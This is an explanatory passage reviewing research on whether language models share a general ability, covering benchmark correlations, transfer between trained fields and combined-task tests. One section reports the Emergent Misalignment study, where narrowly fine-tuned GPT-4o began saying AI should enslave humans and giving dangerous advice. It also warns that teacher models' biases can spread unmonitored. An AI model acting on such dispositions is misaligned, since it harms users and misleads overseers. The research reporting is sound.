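The scores lie exactly on a straight line, so the correlation is 1 and the first component accounts for all the variance, even though we assumed that there is no shared ability. If laboratory A instead spends 1 unit on translation and 3 on programming, B spends 2 on each, and C spends 3 on translation and 1 on programming, the correlation is −1, though the skills are as unrelated as before. In both cases the correlation depends entirely on how the laboratories divided their budgets.

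Time has a similar effect, because later models are built with more computation, better methods and more data, and so do better on nearly every test. Epoch notes that one of the benchmarks it uses, METR's time horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any two tests would rank models that far apart in the same order. Models released within a few months of each other are more informative, because different tests might well rank them differently.

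Krakauer adds that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A developer who collects more of this text, or filters it more carefully, gets more Portuguese, contracts and computer code at the same time. The resulting model could be better at translation, legal reading and programming even if it learned each of them separately. Data that all models share cannot explain why some do better than others.

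Model size is harder to classify. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its score on the general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, argues that the dominant factor in language-model scores is largely a stand-in for size. Size is a property of the model itself, unlike a laboratory's budget, and presumably affects how well the model does each task. But the correlation doesn't show whether extra parameters strengthen a method that many tasks share or leave room for more separate methods.

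A shared ability would also make scores rise together. For example, a model that got better at keeping track of a long argument might do better in law, mathematics and programming.

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether human scores need such an explanation. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor could arise without a single cause, an idea now known as sampling theory. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent elements that all count equally, and every test draws on 800 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 640 elements, or 80 per cent of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.8. Five such tests would have a first component of about 84 per cent, as in the worked example, even though nothing in the mind corresponds to *g*. If each test drew on only half of the elements, the correlation would be about 0.5, close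 to the usual human figure.

According to a more recent account, mutualism, abilities may begin as separate, but each helps the others to grow. A child who reads well learns more history, and knowing more history makes the next book easier to understand. After enough years, children who are ahead in one subject will tend to be ahead in others, even without a common cause at the start.

Both accounts could plausibly apply to AI. Translating a contract and summarising a report could use many of the same small pieces of knowledge about words, negation and numbers, as sampling theory would suggest. Practice at programming might make a model better at logical reasoning, as mutualism would suggest. Under either account, abilities are more connected than the three laboratories are, but less than they would be if a single ability drove every score. Correlations alone cannot distinguish between these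 explanations, which is partly why researchers also run experiments in which they train one skill and measure the effect on the others.

### Removing the time trend

Time is the easiest of the rival causes to check, because release dates are public. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, mostly from the developers' own reports. The table was 58 per cent empty, since old models had never been run on the new tests and new models often aren't run on the old ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which were MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions). On these five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

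He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. The slopes ranged from 9 points a year for MMLU to 34 for MATH, and release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance, depending on the benchmark. He subtracted the line from each score to measure how much better or worse a model did than expected for its release date. These differences were still positively correlated for all ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.71. By the formula given earlier, the first component should be about 1 + 4 × 0.71 = 3.84, or 77 per cent of the variance, which is the figure Krakauer reports.

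So most of the general factor remained. A model that was better at arithmetic than others from the same period was usually better at programming too. In this sample, the correlations do not come only from comparing old models with new ones.

Zhu repeated the exercise with more models and got a less certain answer. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the main factor. When Zhu allowed for release date, the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of nearly 33, so the data are compatible with no effect. When Zhu counted each model once, instead of once for every reasoning setting, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu also reports the comparable result from Kearns's thesis, where allowing for model size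 instead of release date reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

Such a correction can remove too much or too little, so what remains is not necessarily the true amount of shared ability. If models have a shared ability that improves every year, subtracting the time trend also subtracts that improvement, and Zhu warns that the part removed contains real progress. On the other hand, a rich laboratory may have spent more on every skill than a poor one that released a model in the same month, and the correction doesn't remove the effect of that difference. If the three laboratories in the example had released their models on the same day, the correction would have changed nothing. Krakauer's 77 per cent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a shared ability explains.

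### Is the general factor getting weaker?

The title of Krakauer's paper refers to a second finding. He divided the models into four periods based on the methods developers used at the time, then repeated the analysis within each period on four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
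| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall after March 2024 to specialisation. He argues that in the second period all the laboratories improved their models in the same way, with larger models and more data, so every ability rose together. After that, some built models that work through long chains of reasoning before answering, while others concentrated on code or tool use. If he is right, newer models would be less general in Spearman's sense, even as they became better at nearly everything.

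Krakauer calls the results provisional, and his samples are far too small to establish that the general factor has weakened. The last period has only four models. In his parallel analysis, randomly shuffled scores for seven models produced a first component that explained 64 per cent or more of the variance one time in twenty, and chance produces still larger values with only four models. The 64 per cent found for the last period therefore does not establish that the newest models in his sample have a general factor at all. He also suggests that a second factor is emerging, which separates models that reason at length from those that rely on recalled knowledge. But no second component passed the parallel analysis in any group of models large enough to test.

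Saturated benchmarks could produce the same decline. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum, and Krakauer notes that scores above 90 per cent no longer distinguish models well. Imagine four tests that all measure exactly one ability, with some random error from ambiguous questions and the like. Suppose that the models' true abilities have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10 points and that the random error has one of 2 points. The correlation between any two tests is then

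10² / (10² + 2²) = 0.96

and the first component accounts for 97 per cent of the variance. Now suppose that newer models all crowd together near the top, so that their abilities have a standard deviation of only 2 points. The error is as large as before, so the correlation falls to 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5 and the share of the first component to about 63 per cent. There is still only one ability, and nobody has specialised in anything.

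Krakauer's comparison of the two middle periods is better because he could include GPQA Diamond, which was much harder for models at the time. With seven models in each period and all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent. He argues that the passage of time cannot explain this, since models within a period were released close together. However, the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one only six. MATH scores were rising by 34 points a year, so the 13-month period contains a substantial time trend, which would have inflated the earlier figure. The earlier period also includes a wider range of models, from Llama 2, the weakest of the 19, to GPT-4.

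He also found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, after he removed the first component (the general factor) from the five-benchmark data. He concludes that models gain in one area partly at the expense of another. But the method itself produces most of that average. Removing the first component from five equally correlated tests leaves every pair with a correlation of exactly −0.25, whether or not there is any trade-off. The more interesting result is that MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated positively (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). This suggests that hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work may be partly separate, though the data cover only 19 models.

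Two other results are evidence against a collapse of the general factor. Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and reanalysed the whole set at each step. The first component on four benchmarks always explained at least 90 per cent of the variance, and ended at 93.3 per cent. Because this method mixes old and new models, it would partly hide a recent change. But in Zhu's leaderboard from July 2026, which has far more models and newer benchmarks, the first component still explains 79.4 per cent. The two studies use different tests, so their figures can't be read as a trend, but if the general factor had been breaking up since 2024, Zhu's figure would probably be lower.

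### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

Forecasters already rely on the general factor when they describe AI progress with a single number. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, although no model has been tested on all of them. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have none in common. Suppose model A scores 40 per cent on an arithmetic test, B scores 80 per cent on arithmetic and 30 per cent on olympiad problems, and C scores 70 per cent on the olympiad problems. B did better than A on arithmetic and C did better than B on the olympiad problems, so C ranks above B and B above A. B's two scores also indicate that the olympiad problems are harder. Epoch estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together, so it can compare models released years apart even after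 the older benchmarks have become saturated.

The calculation assumes that capability is a single scale, so the existence of the index is no evidence that it is one. How well the index fits benchmark scores is better evidence. Epoch reports that a model's position on the scale usually predicts its scores closely. The median correlation between the index and its component benchmarks is 0.90, with individual benchmarks ranging from 0.46 to 0.96.

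Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that could explain this good fit. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers must do separate work to improve each one. They improve them all anyway because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

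The history of AI offers examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, as we would expect in a contingent world. But training on fairly unselected internet text let early language models overtake specialised programs on one language task after another, which is what we would expect in a deep world.

Epoch ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind its index, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. It estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component gave the main benchmarks positive weights of similar size, but it accounted for only about half the variance, compared with roughly 70 to 90 per cent in the other recent analyses. One likely reason is that Epoch's benchmarks are more varied. They include games, video questions and tests in which the model operates a computer, while Krakauer's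 five core benchmarks consist entirely of written questions and short programs.

The second component was of borderline statistical significance. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model works as an agent, such as operating desktop software or doing office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The post's author struggled to interpret this pattern until a colleague recognized it as Claude. The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

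The author treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, as they perhaps should have been if one ability drove both. The evidence is weak because a second component must be uncorrelated with the first, whose weights are nearly all positive, so it has to contrast some tests with others. Some pattern of strengths and weaknesses could therefore be expected in any data. The match between this contrast and one company's known priorities is harder to dismiss as chance. But a partly deep world could also produce this match, if one ability accounted for most of a model's performance and developers could add to it in the areas they cared about.

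Zhu tested more directly whether a single number leaves anything out, by hiding one of the four work-like benchmarks and predicting its scores from the other eleven. The model's release date and scale alone explained 46 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores, the average of the other benchmarks explained 77 per cent, and three separate factors explained 81 per cent. The three factors' advantage over the average was statistically clear with simple linear methods, but the average predicted better with more flexible methods, which fitted the data less well. For a buyer such as the furniture maker, an overall index is therefore a good first guide to how a model will do on another test of the same general kind. But Zhu did not hide all four work-like benchmarks at once, which would have been a harder test of whether academic scores predict performance at work.

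Epoch's author regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries as stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness, since developers would have little reason to buy such data in a purely deep world. This evidence is not decisive, because training on specialised data could also improve other abilities. The two worlds would differ most if the money ran out. Progress can be just as broad in a contingent world, but developers have to pay for every gain on every benchmark, so improvement would slow on all of them once investment slowed.

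The author suggests that a better test would use an uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual skill. If models that do well on ordinary benchmarks also did well on this one, it would be hard to argue that they did so because developers had paid for that skill. But outsiders do not know what the models have trained on, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract the most attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

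Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to study reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility in people, and gave them to ten models. The overall score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as one would expect in a deep world. But for one part, in which a model must complete a pattern of shapes in a picture, the correlation was only 0.09. The models may have had trouble seeing the pictures, since most of them did much better when the same kinds of test came as text. In a task of searching boxes for hidden tokens, for example, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 with a written description added. With at most ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

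## Does training one ability improve others?

Correlations between benchmark scores come from models that differ in size, data, budget and release date. In an experiment, researchers can change only one thing. They copy a model, train the copy on one field, and test both versions on fields that the training left out. Any difference in those scores beyond chance is transfer, a change in one ability caused by training another.

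In the earlier example, the three imaginary laboratories' translation and programming scores rose together. Laboratory A could test why by training a copy of its model on programming alone. If the programming score rises and the translation score stays at 20, the correlation came from the budgets. If the translation score rises too, the budgets can't explain that gain, because the laboratory spent nothing on translation in this training.

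### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, proposed a measure of how far gains in mathematics carry over to other fields. They first calculate the average relative gain on a group g of benchmarks:

ΔR_g = (1/|B_g|) × Σ_b (R_b^model − R_b^base) / R_b^base

where |B_g| is the number of benchmarks in the group, and R_b^base and R_b^model are the scores on benchmark b before and after training. The Transferability Index is the gain in that group as a percentage of the gain in mathematics:

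TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math

Suppose mathematics training raises a model's score from 40 to 60 on a mathematics test and from 50 to 55 on a translation test. The relative gains are 0.5 and 0.1, so the index is 20. If the translation score had risen from 5 to 10 instead, the same five-point gain would be a relative gain of 1 and the index would be 200. A low starting score can therefore produce a high index even when the gain in points is modest.

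Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, on one set of mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, which here meant imitating a larger model's correct worked solutions.

| Benchmark | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
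|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the imitating copy got worse at programming and at following instructions. On tasks that need little reasoning, the index was 29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for imitation. The same contrast appeared among more than 20 models that other groups had released.

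The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. CoQA accounts for nearly 90 per cent of the relative gain behind the index of 29.3, which would be about 5 without it. For the other reasoning tasks, the paper gives an index of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for imitation, but the indices calculated from its scores are about 84 and 86, which puts imitation slightly ahead. Nearly all of both figures comes from ACPBench, where the untrained model scored only 10.7. Without that benchmark, they would be about 15 and −1. The raw scores are a safer guide, and the clearest case of transfer in them is the 10.9-point rise in programming after reinforcement learning.

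Some of the losses from imitation may not be losses of ability. Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email and counted the tokens that each trained model ranked differently from the original model. The count was 14 for the model trained with reinforcement learning and 158 for one trained by imitation, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The imitation-trained model had apparently learned to deliberate over every request as if it were a mathematics problem.

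### Which fields help which

Other researchers have also found transfer between mathematics and programming, though less reliably. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 released models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the fields the training covered and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Models trained only on code improved by 9.49 points on code and 15.44 on mathematics. Models trained on code, mathematics or both showed no gain on knowledge-heavy tests in fields such as medicine, law and finance, with an average change of −0.27 points.

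The apparent evidence in the code figures that programming and mathematics share an ability depends heavily on one model. The 9.49 matches the average of three code-trained models, whose scores on code changed by +4.6, −6.3 and +30.1 points. The model with the largest gain went from 0.5 to 76.8 per cent on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and from 11.4 to 80.1 per cent on school arithmetic. Yet a smaller model from the same family had scored 67.3 per cent on MBPP before any reinforcement learning, so the larger one could probably already program. Its initial scores were probably low because the scoring software could not read the format of its answers, which training then corrected for both subjects.

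In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects. No copy improved significantly on the other two fields combined, and the mathematics and code copies got significantly worse. There was some transfer between individual fields. The mathematics copy improved at code, and the knowledge copy improved at mathematics but got worse in its own field. When they repeated the mathematics training with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its score outside mathematics rose by 1.41 points.

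Researchers suggest that gains carry over where tasks call for similar reasoning. To test this, they had one AI model label the steps in another's solutions, such as planning, calculating and checking, and measured how much the mix of steps differed between fields. Mathematics and code were closest, at 0.18 on a scale where 0 means identical, while code and knowledge-heavy questions were furthest apart, at 0.69. But the measure gives a single figure for each pair of fields, so it cannot explain why training on knowledge helped mathematics but not the reverse. In practice, a model that has become better at programming has not necessarily become better at reading contracts.

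Mathematics training can also harm programming. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 mixed mathematics problems. The model's average score on two sets of logic puzzles rose from 9.1 to 24.1, but its programming average fell from 67.5 to 60.6. They trained another copy on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and its programming average fell to 29.6.

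Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret. After the mixed mathematics training, the model's score on HumanEval rose from 70.1 to 82.0, while its score on MBPP fell from 64.8 to 39.2. Both tests ask for short programs, so a general loss of programming ability should have lowered both scores. The MBPP prompt included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompt included none, so the model may have become worse at using examples rather than at programming.

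In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will output, or which input it received) and questions about tables. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one field at a time, and on all six sets combined. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other fields, but improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless the training included those fields. The combined training matched or beat the single-field training on most tests.

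Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pre-training. It had probably included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so further training in almost any field could bring out skills the base models already had. It had included far fewer logic grids, so the models had to learn that skill from examples. Training in other fields also improved scores on easy mathematics and code tests more than on hard ones. The method may exaggerate transfer because, for each run, the researchers kept the version of the model with the best average score across all the test tasks, including those outside the training field.

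In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how lopsided transfer can be. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one of four fields. The logic problems were all of one type, working out who is lying, while the puzzles were of 36 types. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on each test.

| Training field | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
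|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Logic training helped mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training produced only a small part of the available gain in logic. If performance on both tests depended on a single ability, and either kind of training strengthened it, we would expect each kind of training to produce substantial gains on both tests.

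The order of training mattered too. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3 per cent on mathematics and 40.8 per cent on science. With the order reversed, it scored 77.8 and 25.4 per cent. In a test with three fields, a model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 63.8 per cent on logic, compared with 87.3 per cent when the order was reversed. Forgetting cannot explain the lower score, because that model trained on logic last. Training on all three fields at once gave 95.4 per cent, better than training on logic alone. Yang and colleagues do not identify a mechanism. Their results fit poorly with the idea that each field simply adds to one general ability, since the same problems should then give roughly the same result in any order.

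### Explanations that need no shared ability

Even when training on one task improves performance on another, the improvement may not come from general intelligence. The model may only have learned to present its answers properly. Yang and colleagues used a science test, GPQA, that offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. Their model began at 8 to 11 per cent, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Mathematics training raised its score to 19.6 per cent, still worse than guessing, so the 9-point rise is not evidence that the model learned any science.

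The puzzle gains after mathematics training have a similar weakness. On one of the two puzzle sets, the training raised the score of Li and colleagues' base model from 0.3 to 21.5 per cent. A version of the same model that had already learned to follow instructions fell slightly after the same training, from 31.5 to 29.7 per cent. On the other set, however, that version improved from 10.1 to 25.0 per cent. So answer format probably explains much of the base model's gain, but not the whole effect of mathematics training on puzzles.

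To guard against this problem, Cheng and colleagues continued each run until accuracy levelled off, so that the model had time to learn the format. They also repeated the experiments with the 32-billion-parameter model, which follows instructions better from the start, and found much the same pattern across fields. Format is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between, for example, mathematics and logic, though it may still account for part of the gains.

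Training in one subject may also improve others by teaching a model to write out more steps, which gives it more room to calculate and check. This may explain some of the gains in mathematics and science, where answers grew longer. It cannot explain improvement in general, because when Cheng and colleagues trained a model on code, logic or tables alone, its answers in that field became shorter as its rewards rose.

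Reinforcement learning may also make a model use a skill more reliably without giving it a new one. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20 per cent of its attempts, so that its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If training raises its success rate to 60 per cent, its benchmark score triples, although it could already solve the problem. Researchers check for this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. On AIME problems, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the Guru-trained version at 64 attempts. On a type of logic puzzle that is probably rare in pre-training data, the trained version solved problems that the original did not solve even with many attempts.

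In other experiments that Cheng and colleagues cite, Qwen models became better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or known to be wrong. If almost any training improves a Qwen model's mathematics, the large gains in the mathematics column above are weak evidence that training on logic or puzzles specifically helps. But even if training only draws out an existing skill, the tasks could still share a modest ability. If logic puzzles taught a model to check its work, and checking prevented mistakes in mathematics, the same ability would be helping with both tasks. Benchmark scores alone don't show whether this happened.

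### When the teacher matters more than the questions

In on-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek used to combine its experts, a student model learns from a teacher model. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) varied the teacher and the field of the questions separately. Some teachers came from the same base model as the student, and others from a different one.

With a related teacher, students trained only on mathematics questions came close to the teacher's level in programming, about as close as students trained on programming questions. With an unrelated teacher, training on programming questions worked clearly better. Sharing an origin with the teacher mattered more than the teacher's skill. One unrelated teacher was better at mathematics than a related one but produced a much weaker student. Mathematics problems that the teacher never solved were as useful for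 training as problems it always solved, so the students were evidently learning a way of working rather than particular solutions.

Transfer from a teacher can also be harmful. One teacher was weaker than its student at science, and training with it lowered the student's science score whether the questions were about mathematics or science. In another experiment, Li and colleagues assigned a model unrelated to the student to teach mathematics and a related one to teach science and instruction following. Increasing the share of mathematics questions made the student worse at mathematics. The science teacher was also very good at mathematics, and its lessons improved the student's mathematics more than the mathematics teacher's did because it was related to the student.

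This casts doubt on the division of labour that DeepSeek intended for its experts. They all came from one base model, so each may have influenced the student in every field. But the evidence comes from much smaller students with at most two teachers, and the finding may not hold for a large model with more than ten teachers.

It also shows how easily a transfer experiment can mislead. Training on mathematics questions improved the student's programming, but the gain depended on the teacher. Someone who didn't know this might conclude that solving equations exercises an ability that programmers use. Still, mathematics and programming are very unlikely to use entirely separate parts of the student's network, because adjusting its answers to mathematics questions also changed the programs it wrote.

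### Skills and dispositions

Some narrow training has much broader effects than any of the skill gains above. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with a program that has a security flaw, without warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20 per cent of its answers were what the researchers call misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

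The flawed code was not enough to cause this. In a control experiment, the examples contained the same kind of code, but the user requested it for a computer security class, and the effect almost disappeared. The model seems to have generalized the apparent intention behind the code.

This is a change in disposition, meaning how a model tends to use the abilities it has. GPT-4o could presumably write a villain's lines before the training, which made it do so more often and without being asked. Interpreting a Finnish lease, by contrast, requires knowledge of Finnish and of leases, which a model cannot gain through a change in disposition. Broad changes in disposition are therefore weak evidence that skills will spread in the same way. They do show that some part of the model's processing affects its answers on very different subjects, which would be surprising if every kind of task had its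 own mechanism.

The distinction between abilities and dispositions is not always sharp. A tendency to check one's work is a disposition, but it raises scores in many fields, so some of what researchers record as transfer of reasoning may be the effect of such a disposition. Dispositions can also spread through distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Li and colleagues warn in their study of teacher models that a teacher's biases could reach fields that nobody monitors, and that using the teacher for only one kind of question does not guard against this.

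### A test on a frontier model

The cross-field reinforcement learning experiments described above used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues found much the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion, which is some reason to expect it in larger models. But the leading commercial systems have already been trained extensively in most of these fields, so a little more training in one of them might have quite different effects.

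A decisive experiment would probably need a developer's help, since outsiders cannot freely copy and retrain a frontier model. The developer would start from a version that already follows instructions and gives its answers in the required form. It would train separate copies on mathematics, programming, translation and contract law, using the same amount of computation for each. Two more copies would serve as controls, one trained on trivial questions that require only a well-presented answer and the other given random rewards. The developer would repeat each run several times, because a single run can do well by luck.

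Independent researchers would write the tests before training began and keep them secret. Some tests would cover subjects that pre-training cannot have included, such as the law of an invented country or the grammar of an invented language. Graders would judge an answer's content and ignore its layout. Each copy would try every problem under two conditions, with one attempt and with many.

Evidence for a shared ability would be that copies trained in different fields all beat the controls on subjects outside their training, including the invented ones, and stayed ahead when every copy had many attempts. In the "contingent" world of separate abilities, each copy would improve only in its own field. Results from the small models suggest something in between. Training in mathematics helps programming to some degree, and the reverse, but neither helps much with contract law. A forecaster could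 then use progress in mathematics to predict progress in programming, but would need separate evidence for contract law.

This experiment would leave out pre-training, where much of a model's breadth begins. To test whether abilities support one another at that stage, a developer would have to train two models from scratch, one with computer code in its data and one with an equal amount of other text in place of the code. If the model without code were worse at reading contracts, the likely reason would be that learning to program had strengthened something that legal reading also uses.

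## Tasks that need several abilities at once

The training experiments described so far test each field separately, so they cannot show whether a system carries results from one step to the next in a job such as the contract memo. Researchers study this by comparing a system's success rate on a combined task with its success rates on the parts.

### The arithmetic of joint success

Suppose a purchasing manager tests an AI system on each step separately, supplying correct material from the step before. The system translates 95 per cent of contracts correctly, analyses 90 per cent of price clauses correctly and writes an acceptable memo 90 per cent of the time. If a failure at one step is unrelated to failures at the others, the chance that the system completes the whole job is

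0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

Failures are probably related, since a badly drafted contract is harder to translate and also harder to analyse. But the manager can calculate limits without knowing how they are related. In 100 contracts, the system makes 5 bad translations, 10 bad analyses and 10 bad write-ups. If these 25 failures all fall on different contracts, 75 memos are good. If they overlap as much as possible, only 10 contracts go wrong and 90 memos are good. For n steps with separate success rates p₁ to pₙ, the limits are

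p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ joint success rate ≤ the smallest of p₁ … pₙ

with a lower limit of zero if the sum on the left is negative.

If every step keeps its separate success rate, the joint rate must lie between 0.75 and 0.90. A rate below 0.75 shows that combining the steps made at least one of them worse. A rate above 0.90 shows that combining them helped. The system might, for example, notice an absurd figure in the draft memo and go back to correct its translation. A rate between 0.75 and 0.90 doesn't prove either. A rate of 0.85 is higher than it would be if the steps failed independently, but perhaps only because the system fails on the same difficult contracts at every step.

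The calculation assumes that the task needs only these three steps. If the system must also work out what the manager wants to know, and does so 85 per cent of the time, the lower limit falls to 0.60. The calculation also assumes that each step is as hard in the memo as in the separate test. Translating a clause in a 40-page contract may be harder than translating the same clause alone, and the harder material would then explain a lower joint rate.

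A low joint rate could also be due to chance. With 100 contracts, the standard error of a joint rate near 0.75 is about 4 percentage points, so a result of 0.70 would not establish a loss. The manager would need several hundred contracts to detect a loss that small. The method is also less informative for tasks with many steps. If each of ten steps has a success rate of 0.95, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95.

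### Early tests of combined abilities

By this arithmetic, the success rate on a joint task can exceed the rate on its weakest part only if combining the parts helps. *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether real models follow such a rule, using 17 models from 2024 or earlier. The researchers tested seven abilities (English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use and handling long documents) and seven pairs of them, such as coding with reasoning, with 100 prompts for each ability and each pair. GPT-4o rated the answers, using examples that human experts had rated, and the researchers converted the average ratings to a scale from 1 to 100.

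Of the 58 reported scores on tasks that need two abilities, 38 were below the model's scores for both abilities separately, and the other 20 fell between the two but closer to the weaker one. The 58 include only cases in which the scores for the two abilities differed by more than 3 points. Among the excluded cases, GPT-4o scored slightly higher on coding with reasoning (73.3) than on coding (72.0) or reasoning (72.8), while Reka Edge, a small model, scored 20.4 on coding with long documents, far below its 39.4 and 37.0 on the separate abilities.

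A combined score below both separate scores may not mean that combining the abilities caused a loss, because the combined prompts may have been harder. Zhong and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty consistent, but for most pairs they had to use different prompts from those for the separate abilities. If the scores were success rates, a lower combined score would be unsurprising, because two unrelated steps that each succeed at a rate of 0.90 have a joint rate of 0.81. But these scores are average ratings of quality, so the limits calculated above do not apply to them.

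The Spanish and reasoning pair is an exception, because its prompts are translations of the reasoning prompts. Twelve of the 17 models scored within about 2 points of their English score when tested in Spanish, and the other five lost between 3 and 8 points. The models' joint scores were usually close to their scores for the weaker ability because that ability was reasoning and the joint test used the same questions.

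The researchers also tried to strengthen one ability at a time by adding instructions to the prompt. Instructions for images raised Claude 3 Haiku's image recognition score by 3.7 points, lowered its reasoning score by 1.4, and raised its score on tasks needing both by 4.6. Instructions for reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.9 points, but lowered its image recognition score by 1.0 and its score on tasks needing both by 3.5. Image recognition was the weaker ability, so both results fit the idea that the weaker ability is a bottleneck, though changes of a few points on 100 prompts could easily be due to chance.

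In the Skill-Mix test, a model must write a text that combines several specified skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the test among earlier work on composition. Such a test is appealing because a list of 100 skills contains about 75 million different sets of five, so a model is unlikely to have seen an example of each. But a writer can often use one skill in the first sentence and another in the second, with neither depending on the result of the other. In that case, success would show only that the model can do several things in one text, which is less than composition in the sense used here.

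Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, distinguished separable combinations of tasks from sequential ones. They showed models ten examples of simple tasks and then tested them on a combination. In a separable combination, each task applies to its own part of the input. If the examples taught a model to add one to a number and to put a word in capitals, "684 cat" should become "685 CAT". In a sequential combination, both tasks apply to the same material. If an asterisk means "use capitals" and brackets mean "swap the words", "( * bell * ford )" should become "FORD BELL".

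The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 got 97 per cent of the number-and-word combinations right. It scored 100 per cent on capitals and on swapping when each was tested alone, but only 37 per cent on the two together. The limits apply because these are success rates, so a model that never fails either task alone should score 100 per cent on both together. Larger models did better on the separable combinations, but not reliably on the sequential ones.

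One objection is that the model could do both operations but may not have understood what the combined symbols meant. When the ten examples showed the combination itself, its score rose to 100 per cent. Combined examples helped much less when the task was a sequence of two arithmetic operations. The same model scored 43 and 90 per cent on the separate operations, 1 per cent on the sequence, and 12 per cent on the sequence after seeing combined examples.

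### Training on linked problems

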